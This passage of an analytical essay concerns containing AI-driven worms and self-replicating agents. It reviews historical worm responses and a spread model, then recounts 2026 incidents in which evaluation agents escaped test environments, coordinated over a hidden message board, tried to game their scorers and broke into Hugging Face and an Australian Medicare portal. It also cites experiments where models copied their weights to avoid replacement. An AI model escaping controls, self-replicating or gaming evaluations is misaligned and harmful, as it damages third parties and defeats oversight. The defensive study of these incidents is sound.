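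Blocking one wording also leaves the underlying weakness, which is that language models can't reliably separate the text they should work on from the instructions they should follow. A company that controls the assistant can stop a particular outbreak quickly, but an attacker can phrase the same instruction in many ways, so the company may have to step in again when someone rewrites the text.

The best real example of a control point in use comes from Shai-Hulud, a worm that involved no AI model. It appeared in September 2025 in npm, a public library from which programmers download ready-made pieces of software called packages. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and keys. If it found a key that allowed the programmer to publish on npm, it used the key to add itself to the programmer's own packages, which exposed everyone who installed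 them.

GitHub, which runs npm, removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked uploads that contained the worm's known traces. This could stop the worm from spreading, because it had no other way to reach new victims. GitHub also announced stricter rules for publishing, including keys that expire sooner. But removing the packages couldn't clean computers already infected or take back the passwords the worm had stolen, and a new version spread through hundreds of packages that November.

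Shai-Hulud suggests that a worm doesn't need AI to spread widely today. It also shows that blocking packages by known traces of a worm works only while new versions contain those traces. An AI model that rewrote the worm's code for each package would make this blocking less effective. GitHub could still suspend publishing altogether, but it would hesitate to do so because so many companies depend on npm every day.

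An API-based replicator has no weights to move, so it lacks the most conspicuous feature of a weight-based one. The Alignment Forum essay *personality self replicators* argues that people have paid a fair amount of attention to models stealing their own weights, which is difficult because the files are very large and some AI companies have begun to guard against it. An agent like those on OpenClaw could instead copy only the text files that hold its instructions and memory, then connect to the same commercial model from somewhere else. The copy would be tiny, could move in seconds, and would reason as well as the best model it could pay for.

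In exchange, the replicator depends on a company's model for all its reasoning, and the company can cut off access. Closing the account would halt all the copies that use it at once. But a replicator could hold keys from several companies, and each company can see and revoke only the keys it issued. Even after losing its last key, a copy could sit on a machine until a person or another copy supplied a new one. Still, the need to keep finding new accounts is a permanent weakness that defenders can attack without knowing where any of the copies are.

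The essay also discusses Moltbunker, a project that would supposedly let agents run on systems outside any person's direct control. According to the essay, Moltbunker is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but a working project of this kind could plausibly appear within a year. That would make it harder to switch off the machines the agents run on. The agents would still need a model, so an AI company could cut them off unless they had switched to an open-weight model.

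Unlike an ordinary worm, an AI agent may also react to being cut off. Air and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when under operational pressure and given access to a cluster of machines. In 2024 experiments by Meinke and colleagues, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* mentions other tests in which models got around attempts to deactivate them. The researchers designed these situations to see whether such behaviour would occur, so the results are weak evidence of how often it would happen in normal use. They still give some reason to close all of a replicator's known accounts together instead of one at a time.

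If the malware runs on local weights, there is nothing comparable to close. Taking down the code wouldn't stop copies that are already running, just as withdrawing ARTEX didn't remove the versions other people already had. The creator could build in a kill switch, as WannaCry's creator did, but nobody can count on that.

Zhou and Freeman, quoted by Cybernews, imagine the result as a "digital slime mold" living slowly on insecure devices. They recommend making such devices harder to take over and preparing for replicators that are "here to stay". Their evidence doesn't establish that replicators would last. A worm without an off switch is harder to remove, but ordinary worms have no central switch either, and many have dwindled as people repaired or replaced the infected machines. A replicator would also dwindle if machines were cleaned up faster than it infected new ones, but nobody has measured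 either rate for a replicator.

### What would settle it

The most informative test for the forecast would repeat Anthropic's eight-device experiment with the model directing the worm running only on captured devices, and with dozens of trials instead of five. If a model with fewer than 30 billion weights reached all eight devices in most trials, that would show that a model small enough to run on captured devices can also be capable enough to spread the worm. Repeating the test on devices with passwords and real flaws would then show how much of that success depended on the devices being left open.

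Testing whether it could survive would require a longer experiment. Researchers could put real TV boxes, cameras and routers on a closed network for several weeks, restart and unplug them as often as people do at home, and remove infected ones at the rate internet providers did with Mirai. If the number of working copies kept rising, a replicator could plausibly survive outside a laboratory. If the number fell even when the researchers made the devices easy to break into, that would be strong evidence against a replicator surviving on household devices, though not against one surviving in data centres.

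Internet providers could help test how well the malware hides. Researchers could mix recorded traffic from such an experiment with ordinary household traffic and ask several providers to pick out the infected homes. They would then measure how many infected homes each provider found, how long it took and how many uninfected customers it would have quarantined.

Control points are the easiest to test, because the services already exist. An AI company could plant keys to its own service where thieves will find them, and measure how long a thief can use one before the company notices. Several companies could then run an exercise in which a harmless program holds keys from all of them, and record how long it takes from when the first company discovers the program until the last one disables its key. Operators of package libraries could publish a harmless marked package and count how many computers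 install it after it is first reported. For worms that spread through prompts, a company can test on its own assistants, without releasing anything, whether blocking one version also stops reworded ones.

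## Why containment depends on what organisations tell one another

A control point lets one organisation stop a worm for everybody. Without a control point, the owner of each infected machine has to clean it, and many owners will learn of the infection late unless somebody who has already found the worm tells them. People have fought fast-spreading worms since 1988, and some of those people recorded who knew what and when.

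### The Morris worm, 1988

Morris was the first person who could have explained how to stop the worm named after him. After releasing it on 2 November 1988, he realised that it was copying itself faster than he had expected and contacted a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth. Sudduth posted an anonymous warning with instructions for defeating the worm, but according to eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, a broken gateway between networks blocked the warning. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, describes a warning from Harvard, possibly the same one, that took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away.

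Meanwhile, other people had to work out the answer for themselves. By 5 AM the next day, a group at Berkeley had published interim steps to halt the spread, and by about 9 PM it had posted patches for all the flaws the worm used, as Spafford recounts in *The Internet Worm Incident*. A warning sent at 8 PM on the first evening and delayed by 26 hours would have arrived after the patches.

Sites caused some of the delay themselves by shutting off their mail, because the worm spread partly through sendmail, a program that handled email. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) calls this a serious mistake, because mail also carried the fixes. Major relay machines went down, delaying some critical messages by up to twenty hours. The worm could survive on a machine that no longer received mail, because it had other ways to spread, and any site that got its mail through that machine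 stopped receiving mail too. The fixes were still available on Usenet, a discussion network, but a number of sites had also disabled that.

Several people had already told Berkeley about the flaw in sendmail, a debugging option that was switched on by default, but it was still on in the next release. MIT's Project Athena had deliberately turned the option off. Sites that received the software without its source code were less likely to have done so.

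The usual estimate, given by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, is that the worm hit 6,000 of about 60,000 connected computers within hours. William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, two scientists at the US defence research agency DARPA, led the response for three days. Teams at MIT, Berkeley and Utah each understood part of the program, and Scherlis and Squires checked the teams' fixes and passed them on.

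Six days later, they recommended setting up a permanent team. The Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, now usually called CERT/CC, opened on 14 November. Scherlis says it was meant to give institutions somewhere to share information they might not want to make public. Its founders expected many such teams to follow. Scherlis says of having a single team for everyone, "Nobody would trust that team sufficiently." In 1990 a body called FIRST began to connect the teams.

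### Conficker, 2008–2009

Twenty years later, the defenders against the Conficker worm were much better organised, but the worm was larger and its author kept improving it. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 members of the group that fought the worm. Those members also commented on the draft, so the review's conclusions are largely the group's own.

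Microsoft issued an emergency patch for the Windows flaw on 23 October 2008, knowing that attackers already had code to exploit it. Conficker appeared on 21 November. Sensors at the research institute SRI had been picking up about 3,000 infected computers an hour, and by 9 AM that day they were picking up 115,000. Specialists therefore knew about the worm almost immediately, but they didn't set up a shared mailing list until 28 January, and the Conficker Working Group went public on 12 February.

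Each day, every machine infected with Conficker generated a list of 250 web addresses and tried to contact them for new instructions. Conficker's author needed to register only one of the addresses to send them. Researchers worked out how Conficker generated the list, so the group could register the addresses first. It needed help from the companies that run endings such as .com and .info, and from ICANN, which coordinates internet names and agreed to waive its fees. By the day of the announcement, the group had registered every address for the next ten days.

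Four days later, a new version appeared that could update itself without contacting any of these addresses. Researchers identified another version in late February. From 1 April, it would generate 50,000 addresses a day, spread across more than 100 national endings such as .cn and .in. The group had less than three weeks to enlist the organisations that run those endings. Nearly all cooperated, and on 1 April the group blocked every address.

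The group's members regard keeping the author from controlling the infected machines as their main success, though the details suggest it was only a partial one. Nearly a million machines had already upgraded to the new version in March, some because the group missed two or three addresses. On 7 April, the author used direct connections between those machines to install fake antivirus software and a program that sends spam. Millions more machines had older versions, which received no further instructions as far as the group could tell. It is hard to know how much of this was due to the group, because the author does not seem to have tried very hard.

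The Conficker Working Group failed to clean up the infected computers. A year after Conficker first appeared, 5 to 13 million computers still carried the older versions, and the number of infections had levelled off. The group needed internet providers to reach the owners, but members mostly approached providers they already knew.

Personal contacts also decided who joined the group. In early February, members were passing around an analysis by SRI, but nobody from SRI had belonged to the group when SRI published it. One researcher who joined late said that "nobody invited us". The group gave information to the US government but got little back except through personal contacts. One member described the government's role as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", which was a little unfair because the government funded SRI's research. According to ICANN (2010), the containment effort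 lasted nearly a year, and people with other jobs did most of the work.

### WannaCry, 2017

When WannaCry struck in May 2017, many owners still hadn't installed a patch that was two months old.

Each copy of WannaCry first tried to contact a particular web address and stopped if it got an answer. Nobody had registered the address until a researcher did, which halted the attack seven hours after it began. Halstead and Righetti call this kill switch accidental. The researcher didn't need to reach any victims or persuade a hundred registries to cooperate.

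The address had to come with an explanation, though, because many organisations block any address they find in malware. Blocking this one would have prevented the worm from receiving the reply that made it stop, so it would have kept running on the organisation's network.

Poor communication explains much of the delay in containing the Morris worm in 1988 but little of the damage from WannaCry in 2017, when owners of unpatched machines had had two months to install the fix. Conficker falls between the two. An AI-driven worm running on local model weights would probably be closer to Conficker, because it is unlikely to have a kill switch like WannaCry's.

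### Who would see what

No AI-driven worm is known to have spread in public, so the following table is an inference from what each party normally handles.

| Party | What it could see | What it could not see | Who needs to hear from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected organisation | The worm's files, how it got in, which passwords it could have taken | Where else it has spread | Partners whose systems those passwords open, its CSIRT, its ISAC |
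| Software maker | Reports of a flaw in its product | Attacks that customers don't report | Everyone who uses the product |
| Security company | Strange behaviour on its customers' machines | Machines without its software | Other security companies, CSIRTs |
| Internet provider | Scanning and large transfers | The contents of encrypted traffic | Infected customers, other providers |
| AI company | Accounts and requests, if the worm uses its model | A model running on captured machines | Owners of stolen keys, other AI companies |
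| Site that hosts model weights | Which addresses download a model | Copies sent from one victim to the next | Providers responsible for those addresses |
| National CSIRT or ISAC | Whatever others report to it | Whatever nobody reports | Its members, CSIRTs in other countries |

Suppose a worm steals a password from a hospital and uses it to log in to the systems of the company that maintains the hospital's scanners. The company sees a valid login from a customer. Only the hospital can know that the password is stolen, and only if it has found the worm. Until the hospital tells the company, the company has to rely on its other defences to detect the intrusion.

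Copies of a worm can coordinate more easily than its victims can. In the Toronto prototype that Guan and colleagues built, copies shared passwords, and each new copy inherited the list of machines still to be attacked. Each copy also reserved its target so that no two would work on the same machine. The victims of a real worm would belong to different organisations, many of which have never spoken to each other.

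### What to share when every attack is different

The easiest thing to share about malware is a file's digital fingerprint, or hash. Identical files have identical hashes, and changing a single character in a file changes its hash. If a worm sends the same file to every victim, the first organisation to find it can publish the hash, and others can automatically search their systems for matching files with almost no risk of a false alarm.

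An AI-driven worm would make sharing hashes much less useful, because a hash of a script that the worm wrote for one target might match nothing anywhere else. Hashes were losing value before AI, since security teams were already dealing with tens of thousands of new virus variations a day. The Toronto prototype had some fixed parts, such as its installation tools, so hashes would probably still catch something, but they couldn't be the main defence.

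A warning about a single exploit has a similar weakness. "Install this patch" was nearly complete advice against WannaCry, but against the Toronto worm it would have closed one route into one or two machines. A list of the flaws used against many victims is more useful than a warning about any one of them. The prototype gained administrator rights in 72% of attempts that involved turning limited access into full control, and in 63% of attempts against flawed network services. For web applications, Windows and stolen passwords, the rates were between 34% and 49%. A victim who saw only one break-in couldn't have known this, but fifty victims who pooled their reports could tell everyone else which weaknesses to fix first.

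Behaviour is harder to vary than code, because any worm has to find machines, enter them and copy itself. The Toronto worm reused stolen passwords, added its own login keys to captured machines and kept contacting its other copies through unusual network ports. A worm built to hide might avoid doing these things, but the queries from copies on weak devices would be harder to disguise. It is odd for an internet camera to send a long series of queries to a machine with a graphics processor, whatever the queries contain.

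Victims should also report which model the worm carries. Researchers could then run that model in a closed laboratory to learn which weaknesses it is good at exploiting, which requests it refuses and how much memory it needs, which limits the machines that could host it. These tests would be needed because the code of an AI-driven worm, unlike that of an ordinary one, doesn't by itself reveal what the worm will try next.

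Behavioural signs are less exact than a hash, so they cause more false alarms. Suppose one machine in 10,000 is infected, and a rule based on behaviour catches it but also flags 1% of clean machines. A company with 10,000 machines would get about 100 false alarms and one correct one. Companies that run models on their own hardware for ordinary reasons would get more false alarms. If several organisations report the same combination of signs (a new login key, a large transfer, then a series of queries), a rule that requires all three signs would produce far fewer false alarms.

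### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate for any real worm. Suppose that each copy makes *b* new copies a day and that they land on machines at random. A share *s* of the machines belongs to organisations that know what to look for, which remove copies at a rate *g* per day. The rest never remove any. If *I* is the number of infected machines at informed organisations and *U* is the number elsewhere, then each day

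*I* changes by *b* × *s* × (*I* + *U*) − *g* × *I*,

*U* changes by *b* × (1 − *s*) × (*I* + *U*).

After the first few days, the total grows at a steady rate

*r* = ½[(*b* − *g*) + √((*b* − *g*)² + 4*gb*(1 − *s*))],

and doubles every 0.69 ÷ *r* days. With *b* = 0.35 and *g* = 1, which means that an informed organisation takes a day on average to remove a copy, the results are as follows:

| Share of machines at informed organisations | Growth rate per day | Doubling time | Growth in 30 days |
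|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.35 | 2 days | 36,000-fold |
| 50% | 0.20 | 3.4 days | 465-fold |
| 90% | 0.05 | 14 days | 4.5-fold |
| 95% | 0.026 | 27 days | 2.2-fold |
| 99% | 0.005 | 130 days | 1.2-fold |

Sharing information greatly slows the worm but doesn't stop it, because machines at uninformed organisations keep spreading it and reinfecting the others. If every organisation were informed, the number of infections would halve about every 26 hours.

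Once warnings reach the organisations that run 90% of machines, warning more organisations slows the malware more than getting the informed ones to respond faster. If the informed organisations removed every copy from their machines instantly, the malware's doubling time would rise from 14 days to only 20. Warning the organisations that run half of the remaining 10% would raise it to 27 days, even if no one responded faster. A system that sends excellent warnings to large companies and none to small ones would therefore soon gain little from improving its warnings.

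A warning helps by letting organisations detect the malware sooner. At *b* = 0.35, a copy makes an average of 3.5 new ones if it survives for ten days (Mandiant's figure for detecting a typical intrusion), but only 0.35 if it survives for one day. If a warning cut detection from ten days to one at every organisation, the number of copies would therefore shrink instead of grow.

The calculation assumes that vulnerable machines are plentiful, which is true only early on, so the 36,000-fold figure would apply only if the worm didn't run out of targets first. It also assumes that informed organisations have the warning from the start, and that any machine is equally likely to infect any other. Some organisations would hear late, which makes the results too optimistic, while others would use the warning to close the routes in before the worm arrived, which makes them too pessimistic. Uninformed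 organisations would also eventually clean some machines, if only by replacing them.

The Toronto experiment can't supply a value for *b*, because its worm didn't accelerate early on as this formula requires.

### Warnings nobody can act on

The strongest objection to this argument is that the owners of unpatched machines often have the information already. The security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the Conficker patch in January 2009, more than two months after Microsoft released it. WannaCry also spread through machines that lacked an available patch, and the Morris worm used a weakness that people had reported years earlier.

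Some owners of computers infected with Conficker couldn't act on warnings about it. Many infected computers ran counterfeit copies of Windows, and their owners were afraid to use Microsoft's update service or couldn't install the patch without other updates. One version of the worm disabled automatic updates and blocked the websites of Microsoft and the main antivirus companies, so owners might be unable to download a fix. People who cleaned a computer sometimes reinfected it from a USB stick.

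In the worked example, *s* should therefore count only the machines whose owners hear the warning and can act on it. If 90% hear it but a third of those can't act, *s* is 60%, and the doubling time falls from 14 days to 4.

The Conficker review doesn't settle how much of the failure was of this kind. One member of the Working Group thought it should never have taken on the clean-up, because the task was impossible. Others thought the group should have started sooner and approached internet providers systematically. Both views could be partly right. The Mirai clean-up suggests that quarantine by internet providers can work, but the Working Group seldom managed anything like that. It did produce a simple web page where people could test their own computers, and two major South Korean web portals used a version of it. But the original page came after 1 April, when most of the press attention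 was over.

Even a perfect warning would leave some machines infected, which is a reason to fund equipment replacement and help for small organisations as well as better warnings. Warnings are still worth sending, because the organisations that can act on them can stop their machines from infecting everyone else's.

### What sharing costs

A public warning also reaches the attacker. A press report on 6 February 2009 revealed that defenders planned to register Conficker's addresses in advance. Their group announced itself on 12 February, and a version that could work without those addresses appeared on 16 February. Four days is very little time to write and test such a change, so the author may have started after the first report or even earlier. The later increase from 250 addresses a day to 50,000 is clearer evidence that the author was responding to the defenders. By late March, at least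 300 people were on the group's main mailing list, and some members worried that the author was one of them.

The group split into smaller subgroups, partly for that reason, but the subgroups didn't always tell each other what they were doing. A small group keeps secrets and decides quickly, but most people with infected machines are outside it, and the group never quite resolved this problem. One member told The Rendon Group, "At some point you have to give information to those you don't trust."

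The teams at MIT and Berkeley found a reasonable compromise in 1988. They published an explanation of how the worm worked but kept the readable code they had reconstructed from it private, because someone could have altered that code and released a more damaging version before most sites had fixed the flaws. A similar rule for an AI-driven worm would be to publish its behaviour and the flaws it uses, but share its working software and instructions only with people who study it. Publishing the flaws would still carry some risk, because the Toronto worm could make use of new advisories, and a worm with internet access might be able to exploit the warnings about itself.

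Another drawback is that the group occasionally took down legitimate websites when it registered and shut down addresses, though it restored them promptly and considered the error rate low. Conficker's list for 13 March also included an address that belonged to Southwest Airlines. Millions of infected machines could have overwhelmed it if the airline hadn't redirected the traffic. According to some analysts, the Chinese authorities took over listed addresses without first checking who owned them. This was fast, but few other countries could have done the same without protests.

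Legal worries slowed others. Some national registries said they needed a court order to block an already registered address, and a few said that the group's request would break their own country's rules. Security researchers were reluctant to help the police if it meant explaining in court how they had handled evidence. A company that reports an infection also has to worry that its account of how the worm got in could help a customer sue it. Laws that require or protect such reports can affect whether a company reports, but it will still consider the legal risk.

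Data about victims is sensitive because criminals could use it to choose targets and security companies could use it to sell clean-up services. The group had a list of insecure computers because it directed traffic from infected machines to its own servers. It kept the data at a university, Georgia Tech, because its members competed with each other and wanted somewhere neutral. Each company could restrict how others used the data it contributed. China kept its own data, and attempts to exchange it with the United States caused conflict within the group.

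Members also worked nights and weekends without pay, and several described burnout. Some national registries later stopped blocking addresses for the worm's newest version because the work took too much time. The review recommends hiring two or three people to run the daily work of any future group, which seems cheap compared with the harm from even a moderately bad worm.

### When there is no time to warn anyone

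Most of these questions are irrelevant while a fast worm is spreading. WannaCry infections doubled roughly every 1.2 hours, which corresponds to *b* ≈ 13.9 in the worked example. If 90% of machines belonged to informed organisations that removed copies within a day on average, the doubling time would rise only to about 1.3 hours. Informing the other 10% would make almost no difference, because removing copies within a day is far too slow against a worm that doubles in just over an hour.

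If everyone is informed, a worm shrinks only when the average copy is removed in less time than it takes to make a new one, which is 1 ÷ *b*. At *b* = 0.35, this is almost three days, long enough for somebody to write a warning, a colleague elsewhere to read it the next morning, and a manager to approve a shutdown. At WannaCry's speed, it is about 1 hour and 45 minutes, which has to cover noticing the infection, deciding what to do and doing it. An organisation that needs an hour to authorise a shutdown would use more than half of that time on authorisation.

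Automatic action has to replace notification whenever the chain from first sighting to removal takes longer than 1 ÷ *b*. This limit depends on how fast the worm spreads, not on whether it uses AI. The Toronto worm was slow enough for people to warn each other by telephone. A hybrid that used conventional code for most steps might spread too fast for that, and a worm with an elite exploit almost certainly would.

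Organisations can still share information in such cases, but their machines have to receive it and act on it without waiting for a person. A CSIRT could send out a description of the worm's behaviour in a standard format, and each member's systems could disconnect any machine that matched it. An AI company could suspend a stolen key as soon as another company reported it. The organisations would have to agree beforehand on whose warnings to trust and which actions to allow in response, since nobody will have time to negotiate during the outbreak.

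Automated defences should start with actions that are easy to undo. Disconnecting an office laptop for an hour because of a false alarm is a nuisance, but disconnecting the system that runs a hospital ward could do more harm than the infection. Attackers could also imitate a worm's behaviour to make the defences shut down a healthy network. It is probably better to separate critical equipment from other networks in advance than to rely on a program to switch it off.

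Automated blocking also needs checking. Registries blocked Conficker's addresses automatically, but human errors in preparing the lists let two or three through in March, which allowed more machines to upgrade. Members later rechecked each day's list just before the infected machines would use its addresses.

Automatic disconnection could also repeat the mistake of 1988, when sites cut the connections that carried the fixes. A quarantined machine still needs to receive patches, and its owner must be able to get instructions without using the same network. A company that has disconnected its email and internet telephones may need a printed list of mobile numbers.

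## How information moved in the AI agent incidents of 2026

None of the AI agent incidents of 2026 involved a self-sustaining worm. The agents ran on test systems that their developers or a contractor had set up, and each agent stopped when its test run ended. The developers did not report any agent copying its model onto a victim's machine, as Palisade's agents did in the laboratory.

The incidents are still useful evidence about containment, because the agents got into other organisations' computers without anyone intending it, and no single party could see everything that had happened. The victims had traces of an intruder and the developers had records of what their agents had done, so somebody had to combine the two to get a full account.

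### Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit software flaws, with some of the models' safeguards switched off. The company intended to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other, but failed. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

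Many of these agents had impossible tasks, so they looked for a way to fool the program that scored them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had said in its first announcement that the agents wanted the test's solutions.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They took passwords and keys, downloaded four private collections of code, and went from initial access to administrator control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

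Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It uses a language model to sort security alerts, and several signals together pointed to a break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company had removed the intruder, replaced the affected keys and told the police. It had also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week. The weekend of 11 and 12 July had probably slowed the company down.

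Hugging Face could describe the attack in detail but couldn't say who was behind it, which model the agents used, or even whether that model was hosted or open-weight. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions starting on 9 July. The actions began two days before the break-in because the agents first went through other companies' services.

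Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and did in hours what it says would usually take days. A small company might not have had the hardware for a model that large. In a worm outbreak, many victims would have the same problem at once.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. At the time, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

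On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged activity on the company's internal systems. Staff saw no connection with Hugging Face until the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

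The two companies therefore made the match with fairly ordinary indicators of compromise. The agents could vary their code, but they still had to store the stolen data somewhere and log in with particular keys. Victims of an AI-driven worm might benefit from sharing that kind of trace first.

They might have made the match on 17 July if they had compared traces then. Hugging Face's public post listed no traces, though it may not yet have found the server name, and a company that is still investigating has reasons not to publish everything it knows. The delay did some harm at OpenAI. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to an internal server. The agents were much better at sharing information. Within a few hours of the first message on their board, more than 50 agents had found the board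 and exchanged over a thousand messages.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes on the server that supplied their software packages. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the server as a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research systems. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The agents overloaded the server on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

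People at OpenAI saw these signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed them and failed to act on them, and the first claim isn't quite right. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board in early July, or did not understand why it mattered, although one of the company's teams had seen it in use almost six weeks earlier. OpenAI accepts that some of the signs could have led to an earlier response.

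One warning went out quickly. OpenAI found the compromised server on 5 July, and the next day it told JFrog, which makes the server software, about the flaw the agents had used. Security teams have long had a routine for reporting flaws to software makers, but they had none for telling another company that an AI agent might be about to break into it, or already had. The report didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents found another flaw in the same software within days.

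The full accounts appeared on 26 August, 46 days after the break-in began. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the METR and Redwood analysis is 91. The METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but they accepted free use of its models. The roughly 1,300 transcripts they had were so numerous and long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

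The outside researchers' brief did not include OpenAI's own response, so the best independent evidence covers what the agents did, while the account of the missed alerts comes from OpenAI itself. That account is fairly unflattering to the company, which makes it more believable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the researchers' report, but the researchers say that nothing important to their conclusions was lost, except where they noted it. They admit that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgement calls.

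In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the attack. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. The company said it would continue to notify the owners of such services directly. A service that rents out computers or storage can easily miss such misuse because the login is valid and the amount of data may be small.

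### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its agents' earlier runs and found an older break-in. On 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States), an agent researching medical spending got past the access controls on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read non-public files and left a small test file on the server. The portal holds totals rather than individual records, and neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the agent reached patient data.

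Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to investigate why the government's systems had failed to detect the intrusion.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and texts the government released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

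The agency's cybersecurity team first read the email on Friday afternoon, during its daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived. The team started testing the reported flaw on Monday 14 September and confirmed it on Tuesday. The agency reported the matter to the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber centre the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Albanese told the public on 24 September.

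The email arrived 83 days after the agent got in. (Counting from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email gives 84.) Apparently nobody knew about the breach for up to 54 of those days, and OpenAI knew for at least 29 without telling the Australian government. A stricter notification rule could have saved those 29 days, but only better monitoring by OpenAI or Services Australia could have shortened the rest.

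OpenAI's wording may have slowed the response further. Its email described a "security vulnerability", though it also explained that a model had already used the flaw to read and create files. Services Australia began by checking whether the vulnerability was real. An agency mainly needs to fix a reported flaw, but after an intrusion it should also save its logs and find out where else the intruder went. Investigators also had to check three other health and crime-statistics systems that the agent might have touched.

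OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts. That would explain the choice of inbox better than the month that passed before the email.

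Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations first and work out the details with them afterwards, saying "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). He also said that OpenAI now monitors training runs as they happen, which had allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours the week before. This is one case, described by the company itself, but it suggests that the longer delay over Medicare was avoidable.

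Whoever receives early warnings will have to sort through them, because some will be wrong. A public tip-off inbox that staff check once a day is a poor place to send an urgent warning. If AI companies are to send more partial warnings, governments will need to give them a contact who is on duty at weekends and knows which other offices to call.

### Anthropic's review

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, the company had found three organisations that Claude had broken into, the first of them in April. (It has since disclosed a fourth incident.)

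Claude had an internet connection it wasn't supposed to have in a test environment provided by Irregular, a company that builds and runs such tests. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the connection. A correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* says that, according to Anthropic, the models had not escaped. OpenAI's agents had to break out of their test environment, while Claude used a connection that was already open.

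Anthropic notified the three affected organisations on Monday 27 July, three days after identifying the breaches, and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the breach. In the most serious case, Claude had obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.

In another case, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour. This control point worked well, and nobody needed to know that an AI model had written the package. But 15 real systems had already run it, including a security company's scanner, and Claude used credentials from the scanner to get further into that company's systems. As with Shai-Hulud, removing the package did not help the systems that had already run it.

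In the third case, Claude scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, then worked out that the target was real and stopped. Nobody at Anthropic learned of this until the July review. An agent that can recognise a real target could presumably also raise an alarm, and giving it a way to do so would take very little work.

Anthropic found the three breaches about a day after it started looking. At least one had been in the company's records since April, so the delay came from not searching sooner. At the Australian hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had since gone through hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches like OpenAI's of Australian government websites.

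Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents accessed outside systems, as Jose and Thomas mention in their report on Medicare. Their report doesn't give dates or identify victims, so the two cases can't be compared with the others on speed.

### How long each warning took

The table counts days from the agent's first access to the victim's systems. For the Anthropic breaches, it counts from the earliest breach and allows for any date in April.

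| Event | First party to know | Who heard from them, and when | Days until the first party knew | Days until someone else heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face | Police and the public, by 16 July | 5 at most | 5 at most |
| Source of the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI, using details from Hugging Face | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | 9 | 9 |
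| Medicare portal, 19 June | OpenAI | Services Australia, 10 September | 54 at most | 83 |
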